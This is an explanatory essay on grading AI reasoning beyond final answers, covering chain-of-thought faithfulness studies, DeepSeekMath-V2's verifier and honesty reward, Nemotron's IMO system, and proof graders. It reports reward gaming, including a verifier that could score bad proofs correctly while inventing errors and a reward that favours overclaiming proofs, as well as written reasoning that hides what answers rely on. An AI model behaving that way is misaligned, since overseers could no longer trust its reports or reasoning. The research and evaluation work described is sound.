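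Their rule is a strict form of justification-sensitive grading. The program scales reliance from 0 to 1 within each group of answers, so a right answer can earn nothing, the same as a wrong one, if it relied on the documents least. That makes sense if the developer wants a model that works from the documents it receives, but it would be a strange way to train a model to answer general questions.

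Removing a source is also an imperfect test of whether the model used it. Abbas and colleagues measured how well removing passages one at a time could tell claims drawn from memory apart from claims drawn from the passages. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test in training, by penalising a model whenever its citation follows planted words. This would need no judge, but nobody has yet shown that it works. A model might learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage and still cite sources it did not use.

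### When support is enough

A reader who wants to know who played the Joker needs a source that supports the answer. If the article about Ledger says he played the role, it is equally good evidence whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. Scholars often remember a fact and then look up a reference for it, and nobody objects if the reference is sound. A passage that independently agrees with the model's memory can make the claim more credible, so Abbas and colleagues go too far in arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

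A citation can mislead readers when the model searches only for sources that agree with its answer. Suppose three of five passages date a battle to 1642 and two date it to 1643. A model that learned the 1642 date in training may cite one of the three without mentioning the two that disagree. The citation supports the sentence, but a reader who opens only that passage won't learn that the sources disagree. A grader can catch this by checking the other passages, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

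Someone judging how the system works needs to know what its answers are actually based on. Suppose a hospital wants a model to take drug doses from its current guidelines. If the model answers from memory instead, its doses and citations may all be correct until the hospital changes a guideline, and then it may keep giving the old dose. A tester can check for this in advance by changing doses in a copy of the guidelines and seeing whether the model's answers change. The new doses should be plausible, because an absurd one might lead the model to disregard a document it would normally follow.

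Wallat and colleagues propose that models cite "model memory" when an answer comes from memory. A system could do this and also link to a passage that supports the answer, which would serve both kinds of reader. But the system would have to detect when it was relying on memory, and Abbas and colleagues found that none of the ten detection methods they compared was accurate enough for this.

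## Written reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, often at length. A model can reach its answer early and still write more reasoning that does not affect it, much as it can cite a source it did not use. Readers tend to assume that the reasoning led to the answer because it comes first.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a large model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer from what was left. Having the full reasoning rather than none changed the answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without written reasoning, the model could already answer most of the science questions correctly, but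 only 28% of the algebra problems.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of written reasoning. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the written reasoning, and sufficiency is whether a reader could get the answer from that reasoning alone.

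To measure causal importance, a program cuts the reasoning after each token and makes the model answer at once. It records the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning. If this probability is p_k after the first k tokens and p_T after all T of them, then

causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

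JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Causal importance is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0% and the other is 100%. A value near 0 means that the model would have given much the same answer wherever the program stopped it.

To measure sufficiency, the program first deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. Another model, the verifier, then follows the edited reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. If q is the question, t′ the edited reasoning and ŷ the verifier's answer, then

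sufficiency = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

Reasoning can be sufficient for an answer but have no causal importance. Suppose a model is 99% likely to answer 95 to "What is 36 + 59?" before it writes anything, and stays at 99% while it writes out the column method. The causal importance is 0 because writing the text didn't change the probability of the answer. A reader who follows the columns still gets a 9 and a 5 after the program deletes "95", so the sufficiency is 1.

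Suppose another model writes 20 dots before answering. Its probability of answering 95 is 10% after each of the first ten dots and 90% after each of the last ten. The divergence between 10% and 90% is 0.53, so the causal importance is (10 × 0.53 + 10 × 0)/20, or about 0.27. If the verifier answers 95 when given the question, the sufficiency is 0, because it can't get 95 from the dots alone.

### Forty tasks trained on the answer alone

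Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it separately on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model wrote that it would find the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and square contained every digit once. It then gave its answer without working out any of them in the text. On another number puzzle, a Llama model of similar size wrote only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, which was the placeholder from its instructions.

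One explanation is that the model did not need written reasoning for many of these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training but made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the model that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate. The low scores are therefore a reason to be cautious about the written reasoning, but not evidence that the answers are unreliable.

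Wen and colleagues' argument that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning does not apply to tasks where the model would give the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point threshold is approximate, since both measures also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH set, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

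All the models in these experiments were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Even within that range, sufficiency generally improved in the largest model, although causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks.

### Making the reasoning matter

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures. One is to train the model on good reasoning before the reward training begins. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions. They then trained Qwen to imitate the reasoning in those solutions but not the final answers.

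With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without examples, and sufficiency ended at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from a plateau of around 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The other remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency).

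A weight of 1 worked best. With that weight on sufficiency, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns 1 point, the same as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. Final accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only rewards, even though this scoring might be expected to produce clear but wrong solutions. Accuracy rose more slowly at first when the reward included causal importance. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other. On tasks where the model almost never found the right answer, neither addition reliably helped it do so.

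The sufficiency test is easy to pass. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can leave out necessary steps and still let the verifier work out the answer. A model could also copy the question into its reasoning, so that the verifier has the question both times. They therefore made a stricter version of the test that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the trained models still improved on it.

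### The dispute in Quanta

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported a wider dispute about written reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that written reasoning improves results, but says the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls the text "mumblings". He suspects it works like the words people mutter to jog their memory, and that the choice of words hardly matters.

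Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the critical papers of summer 2025. He said Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He also thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to object to how they do it.

The article cites several experiments, which test different things, to support the doubts. One comes from Kambhampati's laboratory. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its correct path and the steps a standard search algorithm took to find it. A second learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the steps for a different one. A third learned from the mazes and paths alone.

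On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on the right steps solved 79.9%, the one trained on shuffled steps solved 83.3%, and the one trained without steps solved 10%. The model trained on shuffled steps never wrote a valid series of steps, even when its path was correct.

Each model in the maze experiment learned from its own kind of text from the start, although Quanta describes the experiment as replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning. The result shows that irrelevant steps can be as useful in training as relevant ones, at least for mazes, but not that the model trained on the right steps would ignore them. Testing that would require changing the steps after training and seeing whether the path changed.

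Valmeekam and colleagues then continued the training with rewards only for correct paths. One model, which had first been trained on correct steps for another type of maze, improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of that type. Among its correct answers, the share with fully valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, so the share of flawed positives tripled. In the model trained on the first type of maze, nearly all correct answers still had valid steps. The standard was strict, since a single bad step made a whole series invalid, but the results show that outcome-only rewards can improve answers while making the written steps worse.

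### Dots and removable steps

The article also cites *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, in which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a very small model lists of numbers and asked whether any three numbers in a list had digits that added up to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 12, 34 and 64 qualify, because 1 + 3 + 6 and 2 + 4 + 4 both equal 10. The model learned to do this perfectly if it could write a row of dots before answering, but not if it had to answer at once.

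The model needed special training to use the dots. Its training examples included written solutions whose steps did not depend on one another, so that it could carry them out in parallel. When each step depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, the model did not learn to use the dots. Lanham and colleagues had found that dots did not help their much larger model.

Newer models can use dots without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that dots raised the accuracy of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. In this case, newer models give more reason to doubt written reasoning than older ones do. However, the researchers were able to recover the intermediate values 82–94% of the time from the internal activity of DeepSeek V3 and another large model.

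To support Mitchell's claim that much of the text can be removed, the article cites *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025). They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning at a time and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two probability changes. If the probability fell from 95% to 94% in the first case and stayed at 30% in the second, the score would be (0.01 + 0)/2 = 0.005.

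Roughly 35% of the steps in mathematics solutions from Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of the steps from a smaller Qwen model. In tests on another model, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Many of the written steps therefore hardly affected the answers.

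A step with a low score may still be useful. For example, if a model checks a calculation and finds no mistake, the check leaves the answer unchanged. Changing the earlier numbers partly addresses this, because a correct check should then find an error and fix it. Zhao and colleagues found cases where the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

### Whether newer models are different

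The Apple paper that Bubeck rejected, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero.

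*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds the same collapse on a version of this puzzle, but attributes it to small random errors that accumulate, not to a failure of reasoning. Ten disks require 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake about 36% of the time, and one that gets each move right 99% of the time would almost never do so.

Whoever is right about the puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues mainly studied when models fail. Their results provide little evidence about whether a right answer depends on the reasoning written before it, so Bubeck's reply to Apple does not answer Mitchell and Kambhampati's argument on that point.

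*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on large models. The researchers trained a program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. They compared the probe with a language model that read only the text so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the language model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved almost together, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was still working out its answer as it wrote. With GPT-OSS, another large model, the probe kept more of its lead on the hard questions.

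Boppana and colleagues also compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 of different sizes on the recall questions. The larger the model, the better the probe could predict its answer from the start. A more capable model may therefore depend less on its written reasoning for a given question but depend on it again when the questions get harder, so how hard the question is for the model matters more than how new the model is.

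Outside researchers cannot run most of these tests on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw reasoning. For its solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, although Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought. Readers can check the mathematics in the summary, but they cannot use it to test whether cutting the reasoning short changes the model's answer.

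Bubeck's argument that results matter is stronger, and Kambhampati partly agrees with it. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people decide whether to trust a solution by checking it, not by reading the text that came before it. For questions whose answers a program can check, this is outcome-only grading.

Mitchell's concern is harder to address when nobody can check the answer. Readers may then rely on the written reasoning, which can mislead them. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted its answers more than people who saw only the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

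### Depending on bad reasoning

Even a perfect measure of dependence would not show that the reasoning is valid, because a model can base its answer on a bad argument. Lanham and colleagues demonstrated this by planting mistakes in a model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on reasoning that was wrong.

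In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model after training gave the correct area of a region but described the wrong shape. The region, where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). Its diagonals are both 3 units long, so its area is 3 × 3/2 = 4.5. The model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area also happens to be 4.5.

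The model's text could easily pass both tests. A verifier could calculate 4.5 from the base and height without seeing the question, and the model may well have relied on the same calculation. Yu and colleagues present the example as part of a trend towards clearer and more detailed reasoning. The reasoning is clearer, but a grader who checked the corners would still have to reject it.

Rewarding sufficiency does not prevent such errors either. One model trained that way had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculated that each of the two possible patterns needed 10 swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two numbers were equal.

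Other measures of dependence have not proved a good substitute for checking the steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a model relied on earlier text other than the steps that logically supported its next one. This reliance was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several measures with labels marking which of 1,303 pieces of reasoning were unfaithful. Knowing that the answer was wrong, which a grader can tell from an answer key, identified the unfaithful ones better than any of the measures did.

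The measures can also contradict one another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used several of them to compare two models, and one measure of whether the answer depended on the reasoning ranked the models in the reverse of the expected order.

### Private reasoning and explanations for users

The text that a model writes before answering is often private, and users see only a summary or a separate explanation. Rewarding private reasoning for how it looks can make it less informative, since a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out what its answer really depends on. But the explanation shown to the user is part of the product, so a grader can check whether it is true, whether it supports the answer and whether the user can follow it.

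Private reasoning and explanations for users can also need different qualities. Kambhampati and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's long, wandering reasoning was better for training other models than tidier reasoning was, but people found it the hardest to understand. A developer can therefore leave the private reasoning untidy and have the model write a separate explanation for the user. The explanation does not have to retell how the model reached its answer, as long as nobody presents it as a record of that process. Similarly, a teacher who solves a problem by a messy route may still show the class a clean solution that they can check line by line.

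## Olympiad proofs, where the argument is marked

A proof is an argument that readers can check line by line. When a contest asks for one, graders mark the argument itself, so a correct conclusion earns little without sound reasoning.

### An easy guess and a hard proof

The second problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a (the largest number that divides both) is the same number g for every sufficiently large n. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a problem where checking the final answer is not enough.

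A few trials suggest the answer. If a and b are both 1, the two expressions always equal 2, so g is 2. If a is 1 and b is 2, the greatest common divisor is 3 when n is odd and 1 when n is even. If both are 2, it is 2ⁿ + 2, which grows with n. Most people would now guess, correctly, that a and b must both be 1.

The proof is short, but it depends on an idea that the trials do not suggest, which is to look at the number m = ab + 1:

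1. Neither a nor b shares a factor with m. A standard theorem then provides a number k such that aᵏ and bᵏ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by m.
2. Choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of k. Then a × aⁿ leaves a remainder of 1. So does a × (−b), because −ab = 1 − m. It follows that aⁿ and −b leave the same remainder, so m divides aⁿ + b. By the same argument m divides bⁿ + a, so it divides g.
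3. Since g is the same for every large n, m must also divide aⁿ + b when n is a multiple of k. In that case aⁿ leaves a remainder of 1, so m divides 1 + b.
4. This means that ab + 1 is no larger than b + 1, so a is 1. Swapping a and b shows that b is 1 too.

Outcome-only grading would give the guess and the proof the same mark, but contest graders would not. Ma and colleagues reproduce the marking scheme for another problem, in which contestants must determine whether a certain set of numbers is finite. The scheme gives no points for a yes-or-no answer alone.

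Models have been much better at finding answers than at proving them. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested both skills in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. xAI's Grok 4 got 73.1% of 400 short-answer olympiad problems right but earned only 18.6% of the marks on 30 advanced proof problems. Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems, since Grok 4 earned 46.7% on an easier set of proofs. DeepMind's best system had a smaller gap, scoring 80.0% on the short answers and 65.7% on the advanced proofs.

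Luong and colleagues gave their experts a marking guide with four main grades: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for anything worse. The experts could give marks in between, but the guide reflects a common view that half a proof should earn much less than half the marks.

Marking proofs is also harder to automate than checking short answers. A language model agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 short-answer solutions. For proofs, Luong and colleagues considered their automatic grader a reasonable substitute for human experts but still relied on the experts for their main results.

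### A verifier that could invent errors

Training on final answers cannot be used for problems that have none, and it leaves many flawed positives on problems that do. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs, using another model, the verifier, as its reward model.

DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had one of the company's earlier models attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap scored 0.

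The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors it finds, and gives a score. It has no reference solution to compare against. At first, its reward depended on how close its score was to the mathematicians':

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|.

When the mathematicians scored a proof 0, a verifier received 1 point for also scoring it 0, half a point for scoring it 0.5, and nothing for scoring it 1.

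This applied outcome-only grading to a grader, and it had the same weakness as elsewhere. Shao and colleagues realised that the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while listing errors that did not exist. Suppose a solution to the IMO problem tries a few small numbers and declares the answer proved. A verifier that gave it 0 for a nonexistent arithmetic mistake would earn 1 point. Judges of ordinary answers can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

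Shao and colleagues added a second checker, called a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, then judges whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They trained it on a set of the verifier's analyses that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier that invented the arithmetic mistake would now earn 1 × 0 = 0.

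The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. A developer who tested only the scores would have seen no improvement. But the second checker supplied the reward and also measured the gain, so the verifier may partly have learned to get high marks from that checker rather than to write better analyses.

Better analyses are useful because the model that writes the proofs uses these analyses to revise them. A false complaint could lead it to rewrite a correct step and leave the real error in place.

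The second checker also reduced the need for mathematicians, since it is easier to confirm a reported error than to find one. For each new proof, the researchers ran the verifier many times and had the second checker vote on the errors it reported. They then gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine error. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all the human ones. They agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. However, if every run of the verifier misses the error in a bad proof, the proof is labelled 1, and the next verifier learns to pass proofs like it.

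### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The model that writes the proofs, the generator, tended to declare its work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it assess each of its own proofs and made the assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × Q.

P is the verifier's score for the proof, S is the score the generator gives its own proof, and Q is the second checker's score for the generator's self-assessment. A response in the wrong format scores zero.

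Suppose the proof has a fatal error, so P is 0. If the generator gives its proof a 0 and describes the error accurately, its reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it gives the proof a 1, |S − P| is 1 and its reward is 0.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives itself 1, with an accurate analysis | 1.00 |
| 1 | Gives itself 0 and invents errors | 0.76 |
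| 0.5 | Gives itself 0.5 and describes the flaws accurately | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Gives itself 1 | 0.38 to 0.50, depending on the second checker |
| 0 | Gives itself 0 and describes the flaws accurately | 0.24 |
| 0 | Gives itself 1 | 0 |

The weights give a correct proof more reward than even a fully honest assessment of a bad one, so the generator can't gain by deliberately writing a bad proof and reporting its flaws. For any given proof, the generator's reward is highest when its assessment agrees with the verifier's.

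That is not quite the same as being honest. If the verifier overlooks a fatal error and gives the proof 1, a generator that admits the error and gives itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that claims perfection can get 1. The reward also favors claiming a proof at fairly low confidence. Suppose the generator estimates a 60% chance that the verifier will give its proof 1 and a 40% chance of 0. If the second checker accepts the analysis either way, claiming perfection adds 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 to the average reward, and admitting failure adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. The generator therefore does better by claiming a proof whenever it estimates that the proof is more likely right than wrong, whereas a mathematician would want to be much surer.

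For the hardest problems, the finished system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. On the problems it failed to solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs. These results show that the whole method works, but not how much of the success came from the second checker or the honesty reward and how much from the heavy searching.

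### Nemotron at the 2026 Olympiad

By July 2026, a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, had earned full marks at the IMO (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A year earlier, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems had each scored 35 out of 42.

The chip maker Nvidia entered a system built on its Nemotron models. The system scored 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Nvidia published its models, training data, code and submitted proofs, so other researchers can examine how the system judged its own work. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

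The Nemotron team largely followed DeepSeek's reward but set the weight on the proof to 1 and the weight on self-assessment to 0. A flawed proof therefore received the same reward whether or not the model admitted the flaw. The two systems differed in many other ways, so Nemotron's result does not settle whether rewarding honesty helps. The team kept DeepSeek's second checker in another form by training one of the Nemotron models on about 52,000 examples of checking other assessments, along with examples of writing, revising and verifying proofs.

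During the contest, three versions of the model wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it got full marks in all 16 judgments. If no proof passed, the system revised the most promising ones and tried again.

Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule and two looser ones on 300 proofs from an earlier run. They counted a proof as correct if a separate jury of three leading models gave it 7 out of 7.

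| Judgments that had to give full marks | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule rejected four out of five correct proofs, but it suited the search because accepting a flawed proof ends the search with a bad solution. A correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end if it finds nothing better.

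Using two versions of the model that made different mistakes also helped. One version alone would have accepted eight incorrect proofs, but the other rejected six of them. The remaining two made up 8% of the 25 proofs that the rule accepted, which is a more useful figure than 1.1% for someone deciding whether to trust an accepted proof. One of these proofs had only a minor slip. The other relied on a symmetry that did not hold, and a counterexample refuted its answer. This proof still received full marks in all 24 judgments after Moshkov and colleagues added eight from the third version of the model.

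Similarly, at the contest itself, Nemotron's own verifiers estimated its total at about 32 points, as did the jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of model graders gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, which asking more models would not fix.

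### Polished structure and fatal gaps

Ma and colleagues built a grader called ProofGrader from OpenAI's o3 model. It receives a reference solution and a marking scheme, grades each proof five times from 0 to 7, and takes the median. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points. When o3 graded each proof only once, without the reference solution and the scheme, its marks differed by an average of 1.68 points and tended to be too high.

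One proof from the 2022 Putnam depended on an inequality that fails for some numbers. When o3 graded it with the reference solution and marking scheme, it flagged the error and gave 1 point. Without them, it graded the proof as essentially correct and gave 7. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs on which the two gradings differed most, and 80% had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error.

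ProofGrader still made similar mistakes. It sometimes gave high marks to a proof that had all the sections and lemmas in the marking scheme but a false central claim. It also treated some fatal gaps as omissions. In a problem from the 2024 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, DeepSeek-R1's whole argument depended on the false claim that a certain expression could never be negative. ProofGrader tends to give partial credit for such errors, as if the proof only lacked a justification, even though a false claim can't be justified.

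ProofGrader's marks were more than a point too low in 12.2% of cases and more than a point too high in 10.8%. DeepSeek-R1 began one answer with some wrong equations, then started again and gave a valid proof. Human graders marked the final argument, but ProofGrader penalised the abandoned attempt. If ProofGrader supplied the reward in training, harsh marks of this kind would mainly slow the model's learning, while generous marks for structure would teach it to write proofs that only look complete.

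A score from 0 to 7 is still more useful for training than a verdict of right or wrong. When o3 wrote 16 proofs for each problem, the proofs ProofGrader picked using this scale averaged 4.14 points. A grader that could only mark proofs correct or incorrect picked proofs that averaged 2.48, and picking the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, made by inserting errors into correct proofs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' marks, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and none got above 0.53 without them.

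One solution to a problem about people sharing cupcakes matched each person with single cupcakes instead of groups of neighbouring cupcakes, which invalidated everything after that step. The experts gave it 0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded it 16 times, and its most common mark was 6. It deducted points for the faulty definition but gave full credit for the later steps, as if they did not depend on it. On another problem, the experts deducted two points for an algebraic error. Gemini treated the error as a copying slip and gave 7 out of 7 all 16 times.

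Majority voting does not help with mistakes like these, because the model makes them consistently. A single grading by Gemini was 1.35 points too high on average, and a vote over 16 gradings was 1.38 points too high.

Marking schemes can make weaker models worse at marking. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 gave the cupcake proof an average of 0.69 points when it had only the problem and the proof. When it also had the reference solution and marking scheme, it gave 7 every time. Ospanov and colleagues think that weaker models award the points for each item in the scheme when they find the right words in the proof. All six models that Ma and colleagues tested did better with a marking scheme, but they were marking proofs written by other models. Ospanov and colleagues used altered copies of correct solutions, which probably matched the scheme unusually well and were especially likely to mislead a grader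 that looked for matching words.

Ospanov and colleagues made the marking less generous by having the model write the best case for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how convincing each case is, returning most often to the promising ones. With this method, Gemini's marks were only 0.34 points too high on average, and its agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Part of the improvement comes from a rule that gives the lower mark when two cases are equally convincing. That rule can lower marks too far, and one Qwen model's marks went from 1.81 points too high to 0.98 too low. The method also needs a reference solution, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

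### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids these problems by checking the logic mechanically. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what the author has already proved. A proof that merely has the right sections fails. Lean would also reject the working that reached 36 + 59 = 95 through two cancelling errors, because the step 6 + 9 = 14 fails the check.

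Formal checking is the most extreme form of grading the reasoning behind an answer. It examines the whole argument but is as automatic as comparing a final answer with a key. A developer can reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, without needing a verifier that might report nonexistent errors or a second checker to catch those false reports.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. The IMO problem requires a single number g that works for every large n. A careless translation might instead allow a different g for each n. Every pair a and b meets that weaker condition, because any two positive integers have a greatest common divisor, so Lean would accept a proof that all pairs qualify. Ma and colleagues add that automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into formal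 language is unreliable, so they chose to improve the grading of ordinary proofs instead.

Formal systems have nevertheless done well at the Olympiad. Shao and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level in 2024 but needed intensive computation. A year later, another system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems.

Suppose an AI system proves a long-open conjecture in Lean, and mathematicians confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. The theorem is then true whether the system reasoned its way to the proof, remembered a trick from an old paper, or stumbled on the key idea after thousands of failures. Unlike an answer such as 95, which a bad method can reach by luck, a valid proof establishes its result however it was found. How the system found it matters only for other questions, such as whether the system is likely to prove the next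 conjecture.

When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but they may still want to understand why it is true and whether the same idea would work on other problems.

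## Reward models that judge correctly for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also be right for bad reasons. Shao and colleagues' verifier, for example, could mark down a bad proof for errors that did not exist. Reward models for open-ended tasks, such as writing and advice, have a similar weakness. Many compare two answers, write out their reasons and name the better answer. Developers usually reward them for choosing the answer that people preferred, whatever reasons they give. A random guess would be right half the time, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models trained this way are prone to guessing correctly without sound reasons.

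### Two verdicts on an advertisement

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons for preferring an answer with those of human experts. In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a "count limit" of 100. Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labelled options under a heading that says they are under 100 characters. The experts preferred B and made four points:

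- A never names the product, but B does.
- A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate in these advertisements.
- A goes over 100 characters, but B stays under.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, so grading only the outcome would give both full marks. But o3 made three of the experts' four points, missing only the one about hashtags, while o3-mini made none. o3-mini's reasons included B's emoji, clear labels, and mention of the character limit in its heading. It did not check whether either response kept to the limit, so the same reasons would have favoured B even if its slogans had been 200 characters long.

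### Scoring reasons against an expert's list

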